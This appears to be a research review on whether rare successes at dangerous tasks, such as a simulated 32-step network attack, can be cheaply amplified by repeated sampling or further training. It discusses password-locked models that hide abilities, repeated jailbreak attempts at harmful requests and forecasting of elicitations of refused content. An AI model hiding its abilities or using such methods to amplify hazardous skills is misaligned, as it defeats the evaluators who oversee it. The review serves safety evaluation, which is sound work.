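# Whether low success rates on dangerous tasks predict cheap amplification through further training

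## The question and the terms needed to ask it

Before releasing a new language model, AI developers and some governments test whether it could help someone cause serious harm, for example by breaking into computer networks or guiding work on a pathogen. On many of these tests, the model's success rate is low but not zero. These results are hard to interpret because the model can change after the test. Its developer may keep training it, and so may anyone who downloads or steals its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone deciding how closely to guard a model therefore needs to know whether a low success rate today predicts a high one after modest further training.

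Suppose a model succeeds once in 100 attempts at a hazardous task. Someone who ran it a single time would almost certainly get nothing useful, which suggests that the model is nearly safe. However, several standard training methods turn occasional successes into regular ones, and if one of them would do so here for a few hundred dollars, the model is nearly dangerous. The evaluator has to decide between these two conclusions and needs more than the success count to do so.

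### Evaluations, verifiers and success rates

A dangerous capability evaluation is a set of tasks relevant to some route to serious harm, plus a procedure for running the model on them and scoring the results. *FUSE* (2026), which proposes a framework for such evaluations, distinguishes them from generic safety testing. Some of these evaluations measure hazardous knowledge, while others test the model as an agent, which takes many steps in a row using tools such as a command line. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, including any tool calls.

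The verifier is whatever determines whether a rollout succeeded. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a common format in computer security, the organisers hide a string of text (the flag) in a vulnerable system, and the verifier checks whether the model retrieved it. Automatic tests can verify a computer program. A written laboratory plan needs an expert or another model to grade it, and for the physical procedure the only real verifier is the laboratory result. These differences matter because training on successes requires a verdict on every attempt.

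In a fuller example, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 on a simulated corporate network attack called "The Last Ones". The attack has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete them. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps per attempt.

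The success rate, written p, is the chance that one attempt at one given task succeeds. If attempts are independent, the chance that all of k attempts fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times, and the chance that at least one succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p at 1%, ten attempts give a 9.6% chance of at least one success, 100 attempts give 63%, and 300 give 95%.

Published pass@k figures are averages over many tasks, and pass@1 is the average success rate. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons on reinforcement learning, reports a pass@64 of 0.667 for one model on 30 mathematics problems, which means the model solved 20 of them at least once in 64 tries. These averages don't show how successes are spread across tasks. Suppose a model has a pass@1 of 1% on a set of 100 tasks. If it has a 1% chance of solving each task on any try, its pass@100 is about 63%. If it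 solves one task every time and the other 99 never, its pass@100 is 1%. A trainer would have rare successes to build on across the whole set in the first case, but none in the second.

Coverage is how much probability a model gives to complete correct solutions. Evaluators can't observe it directly, so they sample the model's outputs and check for successes. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, points out that no finite number of samples can distinguish a solution with zero probability from one with a very small probability. In practice, evaluators judge coverage by whether a success appears within a feasible number of attempts.

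### Three ways to use a rare success

In best-of-n, the user runs n attempts with an unchanged model, has a verifier or judge score them, and keeps the best. If the verifier never errs, the chance of ending up with a success equals pass@n, so 300 attempts raise the success rate on a task from 1% to 95%. The user must run another 300 attempts for the next task. The user also needs the verifier at the time of use, so an attacker who cannot tell a working design from a broken one has no way to choose among the 300 candidates.

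Self-training on successes changes the model's weights. In each round, the trainer samples many attempts at practice tasks that a verifier can check, discards the failures and fine-tunes the model on the successes, which makes it more likely to write similar text. The next round samples from the updated model, which should succeed more often. Researchers call this repeated process expert iteration.

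Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, used this method on models they had trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. In each round the model made one attempt at each of 640 problems, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the best 64. They ran 50 rounds, or 32,000 attempts. They scored answers only as right or wrong and broke ties at random, so if a round produced fewer than 64 right answers, wrong ones would fill the remaining places. At a success rate of 1%, only about 6 of the 64 training examples would be correct. A trainer starting at that rate would do better to keep only the correct answers, and would need about 6,400 attempts to collect 64 of them.

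Outcome-reward RL (reinforcement learning that scores only the final result) also uses failures. The trainer draws a batch of tasks and has the model attempt each one several times. Attempts with the right final result get a reward of 1, and all others get 0. The trainer then adjusts the weights to make the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely, and repeats the process with new samples. Common versions compare attempts at the same task with one another, so a group in which every attempt fails provides no learning signal. If the model succeeds at a task 1% of the time, all attempts in a group of eight will fail 92% of the time. In a post about the password experiments, Roger and Greenblatt note that RL raises or lowers the probability of behaviour the model has already tried, so it will not necessarily reinforce behaviour that never occurs.

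### Four claims inside the question

Someone who concludes from a 1% success rate that a model is nearly dangerous is making four claims, any one of which can be false while the others hold: that the model has the ability, that training can make the ability reliable, that this training is cheap, and that the gain carries over to the real task.

Greenblatt and colleagues distinguish between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model *exhibits* a capability if it performs well across representative inputs. It *possesses* the capability if some reasonable prompt would make it do so, where a reasonable prompt is one that does not itself supply the answer. A model that succeeds once in 100 tries does not exhibit the capability, and whether it possesses it depends on how it succeeded. Blind guessing gets a four-option question right a quarter of the time, and Qu warns that when the set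 of possible answers is small, a large number of samples will eventually include correct answers by accident. Random guessing is very unlikely, however, to complete a 32-step network attack.

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) gives a good reason to expect that training can often make a rare success reliable. If a rare answer earns a high reward and a common answer a low one, training shifts the odds toward the rare answer, which becomes the common one once the difference in reward outweighs its initial rarity. Test scores can then jump as if the model had gained a new ability, even though repeated sampling would have revealed the behaviour before training. However, Greenblatt and colleagues found that starting from a very weak model slowed learning and sometimes prevented it. Researchers also disagree about how much outcome-reward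 RL does beyond making existing solutions more frequent, and *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) reviews this dispute.

The cost of amplification depends on the success rate and on how much it costs to run and grade each attempt. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens (fragments of words) for each attempt at its network simulation. At a success rate of 1%, a trainer might use up to 10 billion tokens per success, and training needs more than one success. Qu makes the related point that solutions found once in five attempts and once in 100,000 both count as material for amplification, but pose very different search problems.

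Skill gained in training may also fail to carry over to the real task. Developers train models on tasks whose results are easy to verify, but results on the hazardous task are often harder to check. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cautions that accuracy on written or computer-based biology tasks may not predict performance in a wet laboratory. AISI gives a similar caution about its network simulations, which have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. A model could become perfectly reliable in these simulations and still fail against a well-defended company.

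A later AISI result shows how easily these claims can be confused. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports tests of a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, that is, a later saved version of the same model. The newer checkpoint finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3. It also finished a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, while the earlier version had never finished it. With ten attempts each, the difference between 3 and 6 could easily be chance. The "Cooling Tower" completions are firmer evidence that a model's measured abilities can change without a new release. Neither result shows that amplification was cheap, because AISI did not report what had changed between the versions or what the change cost.

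### Three starting points

How much a trainer can expect to gain depends on why the score is low. In amplification, the model sometimes completes the task, and training only has to make complete solutions more frequent. In the first of two harder cases, which Qu calls "composition-limited", the model can carry out each step when someone sets it up, but does not combine the steps to complete the task by itself. Outcome-reward RL then has nothing to reward unless the model happens to succeed during training. In the other, "acquisition-limited" case, the model lacks a needed skill, and someone has to teach that skill, for instance with demonstrations or new training data. Qu tests this division on three small language models.

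A model that lacks a necessary skill scores zero on the full task, and so does one that has the skills but fails to combine them. To tell these cases apart, the evaluator has to test the parts. Qu proposes checking each skill in isolation, and also giving the model the first few steps of a correct solution to see whether it can finish. In AISI's original test, for example, Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 of the 32 steps and never finished. That average doesn't show whether it lacked a skill that the later steps require or had every skill but failed to combine them over a long chain of steps.

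The line between rare success and no success also depends on the number of attempts. A model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts will fail all of 100 attempts 99% of the time, and an evaluator could wrongly conclude that it lacks the necessary skills. Qu therefore treats the cases as regions that gradually merge, with boundaries that depend on the training method and the number of rollouts.

### An early warning, or a fluke

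One view is that any nonzero success rate is an early warning. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* set a numerical rule based on this view in September 2023. In its tests of autonomous operation, which used tasks that would take a human expert roughly two to eight hours, Anthropic counted a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in 10 tries, because a 10% success rate "can likely be easily improved". Anthropic gave no experimental support for this expectation. The rule has since been dropped, and a critic quoted in the online discussion *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* complained that the 2024 version had given up numerical thresholds.

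The rule is no longer in use, but the reasoning behind it still is. METR (2024), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, advised evaluators to measure what a model could do after a plausible amount of further improvement, partly because outsiders can fine-tune a model whose weights have been published or stolen. In a companion report, METR (2024) described adding a safety margin to cover such gains. Elicitation is the prompting, tools, sampling or training that evaluators use to find out how well a model can perform. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes one purpose of elicitation as putting an upper bound on what a human adversary could achieve by modifying the model. On this view, a success rate of 1 in 100 describes the model before an adversary has modified it.

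The opposing view is that a low success rate mostly reflects luck, noise or easy items. METR's own guidelines lend this some support by listing nonzero success on very hard tasks as a red flag about the test, since it may mean that a lucky guess can score well. The score may also reflect contamination, where test items resemble text the model saw in training. In 2024, Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card* reported that the model scored 30% on a task that involved finding a software vulnerability. Anthropic's expert advisers read the transcripts and were not alarmed, because the model had needed substantial hints and the test assumed that the attacker had already reached the difficult last step. But Anthropic added that better prompting and fine-tuning might fix some of the model's failures.

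Noise is a problem at these rates, though it does not favour either side. One success in 100 independent attempts is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true success rate from about 0.03% to 5.4%. The next success would take some 4,000 attempts on average at the bottom of that range and fewer than 20 at the top. Even with no successes in 100 attempts, the true rate could be about 3%. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes the same difficulty with rare security flaws in code that models write. There, 2,000 rollouts per model typically turned up no flaws, and it took a few hundred thousand in total to tell two models apart. An evaluator with a single success and a limited budget can learn something without running more attempts by reading the transcript, which may show whether the model worked out the solution or found it by chance.

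## What repeated sampling reveals about rare successes

Repeated sampling, or running the same model on a task many times, can show how rare successes are, which tasks they fall on and whether they are genuine. All of this matters to a trainer who hopes to build on them. Sampling leaves the weights unchanged, so it can't show what further training would achieve. But it does set a lower bound on the danger, because anyone with access to the model and a good verifier can already get any success that turns up in a few hundred attempts.

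### What a run of failures rules out

An evaluator can also use the pass@k formula to estimate an upper bound on the success rate from a run of failures. If the true rate were 1% or higher, 299 failures in a row would happen at most 5% of the time, so seeing them rules out a rate that high with 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 failures. As a rule of thumb, the 95% upper bound after n failures in a row is about 3/n.

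Short tests rule out very little. After no successes in 10 attempts, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is 26%, and a model with a true rate of 10% will fail all 10 attempts 35% of the time. Testing more tasks doesn't lower the bound for each one. If a model fails 10 times at each of 100 tasks, the 1,000 failures bound its average success rate at about 0.3%, but its rate on any one task could still be 26%, and the evaluator may care mostly about one task.

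The bounds also hold only for the prompt, tools and token budget that the evaluator used. AISI found that no model it tested could complete "The Last Ones", its simulated 32-step network attack, with fewer than 30 million tokens. An evaluator who capped attempts at 10 million tokens could have recorded 3,000 failures and calculated an upper bound of 0.1% on the success rate of a model that finished 3 of 10 attempts when allowed 100 million tokens.

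### Averages over unequal tasks

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives a real example of an average success rate that misleads because tasks differ in difficulty. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from 2024, has an average success rate of 27% per try on 128 mathematics problems. If the problems were equally hard, it would solve 96% of them within ten tries each. The measured rates for each problem give only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of them.

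Iyengar's data came from *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), in which several models attempted each problem 10,000 times. Gemma-2B, a very small model, solved programming-contest problems 0.02% of the time on average, and 10,000 attempts solved 7.1% of them at least once. That is a 300-fold increase, but the model would have solved 86% if it had had a 0.02% chance on every problem. Its successes were concentrated on a few problems, and it failed all 10,000 attempts on each of the other 93%. Models from the Pythia family solved none of the contest problems in 10,000 attempts each. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia's training data contained too little code, which would make this a case of a missing skill.

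Brown and colleagues also found that coverage usually rises smoothly with the number of attempts, roughly following a power law. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) noted that this is odd, because the chance of failing every attempt at a single task falls exponentially. Each extra attempt multiplies it by 1 − p, where p is the chance that one attempt succeeds. Under a power law, failure falls much more slowly, shrinking by the same factor only with each tenfold increase in attempts. Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed that both patterns occur in the same data, for Pythia models on 128 mathematics problems and for leading models under repeated attempts to make them comply with 159 harmful requests.

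The average failure rate follows a power law because of how success rates are distributed near zero. After k attempts, a model has almost certainly solved the tasks with success rates far above 1/k and almost none of those with rates far below it, so the remaining failures come mostly from very hard tasks. If the share of tasks with a success rate below x shrinks in proportion to x^b as x approaches zero, the average failure rate shrinks in proportion to k^(−b). Schaeffer and colleagues proved that this distribution produces a power law and, under mild conditions, that a power law requires such a distribution.

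For example, if success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then b is 1 and the average failure rate after k attempts is 1/(k + 1), or 9% after 10 attempts and 1% after 100. By comparison, a single task with a 50% success rate has only a 0.1% chance of failing ten times in a row. If b is 0.3, many more tasks have success rates near zero, and making ten times as many attempts only halves the average failure rate. The theory also explains why Llama 3 8B was an exception, with an average success rate that rose faster than a power law. Attackers got the model to comply with every harmful request within the permitted number of attempts, so no request had a success rate near zero.

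Brown and colleagues described the shape of the curve, and Schaeffer and colleagues showed that it reflects how success rates are spread across tasks. A trainer can use the curve to estimate how many more tasks will yield a first success if the sampling budget grows tenfold. It is of little use for predicting success on a particular hazardous task, whose success rate could lie anywhere in that spread. A trainer also cannot tell from a still-rising curve how many of the unsolved tasks have a tiny success rate and how many have a rate of zero.

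### Forecasting rare events from small samples

Making ten thousand attempts per task is practical for short mathematics problems but not for attacks that use up to 100 million tokens each. Several groups have therefore tried to predict pass@k at large k from a few attempts per task. Schaeffer and colleagues estimated the distribution of success rates across tasks and calculated the pass@k curve from it. On artificial data with a known exponent b, this method had about a tenth of the error of fitting a line to the observed curve.

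Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) found in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* that this method consistently underestimates pass@k at large k, which would lead a safety evaluation to understate the risk. They fitted a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, directly to the counts of successes and attempts, and made more attempts at the tasks with the fewest successes. Of the methods they compared, theirs gave the most accurate forecasts on three datasets with 10,000 recorded attempts per problem.

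However, the best method is still unsettled. When Iyengar projected from 32 attempts per task to as many as 8,192, a simple power-law fit missed the true coverage by 2.6 percentage points on average, and a method based on the spread of success rates missed by 3.3. Kazdan and colleagues assume that each attempt is independent and has a fixed chance of success, which excludes systems that revise their work after feedback. They can't measure success rates below 1 in 10,000 with their data.

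Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolated across different queries instead of repeated attempts at one task. They wanted to predict whether any of the many queries a model receives after release would elicit content it normally refuses to provide. For each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances, they had a language model write 100,000 queries asking how to make the substance. They estimated each query's "elicitation probability", the chance that the response contains the harmful content.

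In most of the experiments, the researchers chose one harmful answer in advance and, instead of sampling, computed the probability that the model assigns to it or to a revealing keyword within it. This takes a single pass through the model and can measure probabilities far too small to detect by sampling.

To make a forecast, Jones and colleagues took a small set of queries, such as 1,000, and kept the ten with the highest elicitation probabilities. They converted each probability p to a score, −log(−log p). Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score should fall linearly as that score rises. They fitted a line to the ten points and extended it to estimate the highest elicitation probability among 100,000 queries.

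When Jones and colleagues forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their predictions were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all the sizes they tried. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or about 50-fold, so the remaining misses could be large. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. In a smaller test, they sampled responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a keyword anywhere in each response. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the best query would work more than half the time.

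The forecasts assume that later queries resemble the tested ones and that users don't adapt their wording to what works. They also depend heavily on which ten queries score highest. They are of limited use for predicting amplification because they mostly concern information that the model has but normally withholds. A network attack can succeed in many ways, so there is no single answer whose probability an evaluator could calculate. The experiments do show that the chance of success can vary enormously with the wording of a request. A 1% success rate averaged over 100 prompts could come from one prompt that works every time, and anyone who finds that prompt would not need to train the model further.

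### What best-of-n needs from a verifier

With a perfect verifier, best-of-n turns any success rate above zero into a reliable result if the user can afford enough attempts. Real verifiers sometimes accept wrong answers, and this matters most when right ones are rare. Iyengar derived an exact formula for a user who picks at random among the attempts that the verifier accepts. Let t be the chance that the verifier accepts a correct attempt and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. As the number of attempts grows, the chance that the chosen attempt is correct approaches

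t·p / (t·p + f·(1 − p))

and no further sampling can raise it. The table gives this limit for a verifier that accepts every correct attempt.

| Success rate of one attempt | Verifier accepts 5% of wrong attempts | Verifier accepts 1% of wrong attempts | Verifier accepts 0.1% of wrong attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 69% | 92% | 99% |
| 1% | 17% | 50% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 9% | 50% |

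A verifier that works well for a competent model can be nearly useless for one that rarely succeeds, because most of the attempts it accepts may be wrong. Self-training that keeps every accepted attempt would then fine-tune the model mostly on wrong ones.

When Brown and colleagues raised the number of samples per mathematics problem from 100 to 10,000, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage (the share of problems with at least one correct sample) rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. But when they tried to select the correct answers by majority vote and with a reward model (a model trained to score answers), the accuracy of the method that improved most rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. A majority vote will never select a correct answer that appears once in 1,000 samples.

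More judges help only if they make different mistakes. Iyengar examined 11,015 wrong answers to mathematics problems and found that a third of them were accepted as correct by at least six of eight language-model judges. On those problems, taking a majority of nine verdicts instead of relying on one made almost no difference. On a set of difficult science questions, where extra verdicts filtered out wrong answers, the majority vote raised the success rate by up to 4.8 percentage points.

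Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed that imperfect unit tests cap the accuracy of resampling, no matter how many samples are drawn. They found that the best number of attempts is often below 10 when wrong submissions are penalized, and that the rate of false passes was closely related to how good the model was. Iyengar confirmed this relationship for 17 models on a set of programming problems. The basic tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from the much stronger GPT-4o. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a verifier's error rate measured on one model holds for a better one, or for the same model after more training.

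### Lucky guesses and other false successes

The same errors affect an evaluator who only counts successes. If a model never solves a task but the verifier wrongly passes 1% of its attempts, the measured success rate is 1%. Brown and colleagues found that for 11.3% of the problems in a popular software benchmark, the same program could pass the tests on one run and fail on another, and some of the model's programs passed only by chance.

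They also checked by hand whether the reasoning was sound in 105 correct answers that Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave to school-level word problems. On problems that the model solved more than 10% of the time, the reasoning was sound in 85 of 90 cases. On those it solved less often, it was sound in 11 of 15. Three of the other four came from a problem with a mistake in the answer key, where the model was marked correct for giving the same wrong answer. Fifteen cases are too few for a firm estimate, but they suggest that most rare successes on such problems are genuine, and that unsound reasoning is more common among rare successes than among frequent ones.

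One way to guard against flukes is to require more than one success. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study from AISI, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) counted a task as within a model's reach only if the model solved it in at least two of five runs. A fluke that happens in 1% of runs passes this test about 0.1% of the time, but a model with a genuine success rate of 10% passes only 8% of the time. The rule suits comparing what different models can do dependably, which is how McFadyen and colleagues used it. It would discard most of the rare successes that a trainer could build on. An evaluator looking for rare successes has to keep single successes and check each one.

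### When failed attempts have a price

This arithmetic assumes that a failed attempt uses up only computing time. A failed intrusion can also alert the defender, and a failed laboratory procedure uses up materials. The formula for imperfect verifiers covers the risk of detection if t is 1 and f is the chance that a failed attempt leads the defender to shut the attacker out. An attacker with a 1% success rate and a 5% chance of being shut out after each failure has a 17% chance of ever succeeding, even with no other limit on attempts. At the same success rate, a laboratory procedure would need 300 attempts to make success nearly certain, which is impossible for someone with materials for only ten.

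AISI's simulated networks impose no penalty for setting off alarms, so a pass@k measured on them applies to an attacker who can fail without consequence. AISI has also tested models in a staging environment with the same detection systems as its production environment, which is closer to what a real intruder would face. The penalty matters less to attackers who can build a copy of the target, because they can fail hundreds of times on the copy and use only the version that worked.

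Independence between attempts also matters, because if they all share the same misconception, 100 of them may be little more likely to succeed than one. Different models also tend to fail on the same problems, which limits the gain from switching between them. Iyengar calculated that mixing Llama-3-8B-Instruct with Gemma-7B on mathematics problems should add 5 percentage points if their failures were unrelated, but the actual gain was 1.6. In another benchmark, 26 of the 500 real software issues went unsolved by all 175 AI systems that developers had submitted.

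### Repeated attempts at long agent tasks

Most of the evidence on repeated sampling comes from short problems, but many dangerous tasks take an agent hours. Each attempt at such a task needs many tokens, so the user has to choose between a few long runs and many short ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten shorter runs that used the same total number of tokens. Splitting the budget raised the share solved from 42% to 61% on a benchmark of difficult exam questions. The gains were much smaller on tasks that require work in a persistent environment, from 66% to 72% on command-line tasks and from 67% to 70% on software engineering. Newer models generally gained less from splitting, and a few did better with one long run.

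For cyberattacks, the length of each run seems especially important. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that performance on two simulated attacks rose by a similar amount with each tenfold increase in computing power, with no sign of levelling off. A user who split 100 million tokens evenly among ten attempts at "The Last Ones", one of these attacks, would have given each attempt 10 million, but no tested model finished with fewer than 30 million.

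Agents also fail for reasons that have little to do with skill. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined recorded runs on two sets of research and software tasks. On one set, agents chose to stop early in 66% of runs. Similar runs that kept going gained 4.8 points out of 100 on one set and 7.2 on the other. Starting a new run whenever an agent quit added 4.4 and 3.5 points within the original time limit, but replacing an agent that was still working lowered the score. A low success rate on a long task may partly reflect agents giving up, which a user can address without training.

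*MolmoWeb* (2026) reports that the success rate of a family of small models that operate websites rose by more than 20 percentage points when they had four attempts instead of one. A language model judged the attempts, so any failure it wrongly marked as a success counted towards the gain. Users can also select among possible actions within a single attempt. In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026), Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues had one model propose several actions at each step and another choose among them, which improved accuracy on long command-line tasks by 5–10%.

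Independent attempts eventually bring diminishing returns, even with automatic scoring. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran about 100 independent agents on each of 12 long tasks, using the same 27-billion-parameter model throughout. The best of 50 agents achieved 81% to 100% of the improvement that 100 agents brought. These tasks award graded scores. If the scores follow a bell curve, the expected best of n attempts exceeds the average by roughly √(2 ln n) standard deviations, so going from 100 attempts to 10,000 would increase that advantage by only about 40%.

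Wang and colleagues got better results by letting agents share what they found. They grouped the same 100 agents into ten teams of ten, gave each team a forum for posting notes, and kept the best result from any team. This beat the best of 100 separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks, and the gains were largest where single agents rarely succeeded. On a task that involved writing a computer-checkable mathematical proof, the best separate agent scored 19 out of 100 and the best team scored 55. On a browser exploitation task, the best team scored about 17% higher than the best separate agent. These gains came without any change to the model's weights, but a forecast based on independent attempts would have missed them.

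## What theory says about learning from rare successes

Training on rare successes makes them more common, while repeated sampling only finds them. Theory explains why this increase is slow at first. It also gives a rough idea of how much more training is needed when the starting success rate is lower, and of when rewarding only final results stops being enough.

### Why rare successes teach slowly

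Outcome-reward RL adjusts a model's weights in the direction that raises its success rate fastest. Let π(τ) be the probability that the model produces a particular rollout τ. The success rate p on a task is the sum of π(τ) over all successful rollouts. The symbol ∇ (the gradient) stands for the direction of steepest increase, and because ∇π(τ) = π(τ) ∇log π(τ),

∇p = p · S

where S is the average of ∇log π(τ) over successful rollouts. A step in the direction S makes the successful rollouts more likely. Let F be the same average over failed rollouts. Probabilities always add up to 1, so the average over all rollouts is zero: p · S + (1 − p) · F = 0. Combining the two equations gives

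∇p = p(1 − p) · (S − F)

The difference S − F points toward what the successes have in common and away from what the failures have in common. The factor p(1 − p), where p is the success rate, sets the strength of the training signal. It is 0.25 at a success rate of 50%, 0.09 at 10%, 0.0099 at 1% and 0.001 at 0.1%, so the signal is about 25 times weaker at 1% than at 50%.

In practice, the trainer estimates this gradient from a group of attempts at the same task. In the simplest version, each attempt's weight is its reward minus the group's average reward. If one attempt in 16 succeeds, the success gets a weight of 15/16 and each failure gets −1/16. If all 16 fail or all 16 succeed, every weight is 0, so the group provides no learning signal.

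The chance that a group of 16 attempts contains at least one success is 81% at a success rate of 10%, 15% at 1% and 1.6% at 0.1%. At 0.1%, the trainer has to run about 63 groups, or 1,000 attempts, to get one the model can learn from. Changing the group size doesn't help much, because at any group size the first success takes about 1/p attempts on average, where p is the success rate.

### How long it takes to reach 50%

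A toy model shows how much the starting rate matters. Suppose that there is only one task and that training adjusts only one number, the log-odds of success, ln(p/(1 − p)). This number is 0 at a success rate of 50% and about −4.6 at 1%. Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let Gains FADE*, track tasks on the same scale and work out how much weight more than 20 training methods put on a task with success rate p. Three of these weights are:

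- p(1 − p) for plain average reward, the version derived above.
- √(p(1 − p)) for group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that DeepSeek used to train its R1 reasoning model. GRPO divides each attempt's weight by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.
- 1 − p for maximum likelihood reinforcement learning (MaxRL), which divides by the group's average reward instead.

If the log-odds of success rise at a rate equal to the weight, integrating gives the time needed to reach a 50% success rate. If o is the starting odds, p/(1 − p), this time is 1/o − o − 2 ln o for plain average reward, 2(1/√o − √o) for GRPO, and 1 − o − ln o for MaxRL.

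| Starting success rate | Plain average reward | GRPO weighting | MaxRL weighting | MaxRL weighting, groups of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 1% | 108 | 20 | 6 | 11 |
| 0.1% | 1,013 | 63 | 8 | 72 |

These times are illustrative, not measured. They can't be compared directly across columns, because a trainer can speed up or slow down any method by changing its step size. Within a column, they show how the time grows as the starting success rate falls. Lowering the starting rate from 10% to 0.1% multiplies the time by 76 under plain average reward, by 12 under GRPO and by less than 3 under MaxRL. The GRPO column agrees with a result in *Rate or Fate?* (2026), where the success rate p under GRPO with an error-free verifier changes at a speed proportional to [p(1 − p)]^(3/2), which is very slow near 0% and 100%.

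The toy model also predicts that progress will be hard to see at first. Under plain average reward, a task that starts at a 0.1% success rate takes 1,013 units of training to reach 50%, and the first 905 only bring it to 1%. Tests every 100 units would show a success rate below 1% the first nine times and about 10% the tenth. A flat score early in training is therefore weak evidence that training has failed.

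MaxRL does better on rare successes because it has a different goal. Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, proposed raising the average of log p across tasks instead of the average of p. Since ∇log p = ∇p/p, a task at 1% counts 100 times as much as it would under plain average reward. They also showed that

∇log p = ∇pass@1 + ½ ∇pass@2 + ⅓ ∇pass@3 + …

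Ordinary outcome-reward RL keeps only the first term, while the later ones give credit for successes that appear only after many attempts.

Since ∇p = p · S, ∇log p equals S, the average over successes alone. Self-training that collects the same number of correct attempts for every task therefore begins with the same weighting as MaxRL. When successes are rare, the extra work is then in searching for correct attempts rather than in the training steps.

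Tajwar and colleagues tested the idea by training an image classifier with a reward of 1 for the right label and 0 otherwise. In this setting they could compute the exact gradient of log p for comparison. Training on plain average reward made no meaningful progress from a low initial success rate, even with 1,024 attempts per image. MaxRL learned from the same sparse successes, and with enough attempts it closely matched training on the exact gradient. This supports the claim that the weighting of successes can matter as much as their number, although choosing one label is much simpler than completing a long task.

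However, a low starting rate barely slows MaxRL only if the success rate is known accurately. At a true rate of 0.1%, a success should get a weight of 999. In a group of 16 attempts, a lone success makes the measured rate 1/16, so its weight is only 15. Decugis and colleagues proved that with groups of G attempts, the extra emphasis on rare successes never exceeds G − 1, so the theoretical weighting holds only when the true success rate p is well above 1/G. The last column of the table applies their formula to groups of 16, and training from a 0.1% success rate then takes 72 units of time instead of 8. GRPO has a similar cap, since a lone success in a group of 16 gets a weight of about 3.9 however rare success is. A trainer can raise the cap with larger groups, but each step then requires more attempts.

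Giving more weight to the hardest tasks also makes training noisier, because the signal from each one comes from very few successes. When Decugis and colleagues trained models on competitive programming, the methods with the best pass@100 put the most weight on tasks with success rates between 25% and 40%.

GRPO often includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derived a formula for the success rate after each round and proved that a rate that starts above zero settles at a higher value. The improvement can be small. For a task that starts at 1%, the formula gives a final rate of nearly 100% when the penalty's strength is 1, but only 2% when it is 10. The proof assumes that the trainer knows the success rate exactly and finds the best possible model in every round. It supports the view that training amplifies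 rare successes, but it gives no estimate of how many attempts this takes.

### The base model barrier

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, did estimate that number. They count reward queries, meaning attempts that the trainer submits to a verifier. Let α be the chance that the base model, the model before this training, writes the correct answer to a given task, and let ε be the error rate that the trainer is willing to accept afterwards. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of queries needed is proportional to

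(1/α + 1/ε) / γ²

where γ, the margin, measures how clearly the correct answer stands out from the alternatives. For a target error of 10%, the sum in brackets is 20 if the model starts at 10%, 110 if it starts at 1% and 1,010 if it starts at 0.1%. When success is rare, the cost is roughly inversely proportional to the starting rate. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also proved that, in the worst case, no method that learns only from final results can do much better.

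An inverse relationship between the success rate and the number of queries needed is manageable at success rates of 1% or even 0.01%, but it becomes a barrier when the base model does no better than chance on a long answer. A random guess at an answer of N tokens, each with k possible values, is correct with probability 1/k^N, and the number of queries needed can grow as fast as k^N. With 32 possible values per token and 128 tokens, that is more than 10^192 queries. Such a task lies outside the base model's coverage, and no realistic amount of sampling would produce a success to learn from.

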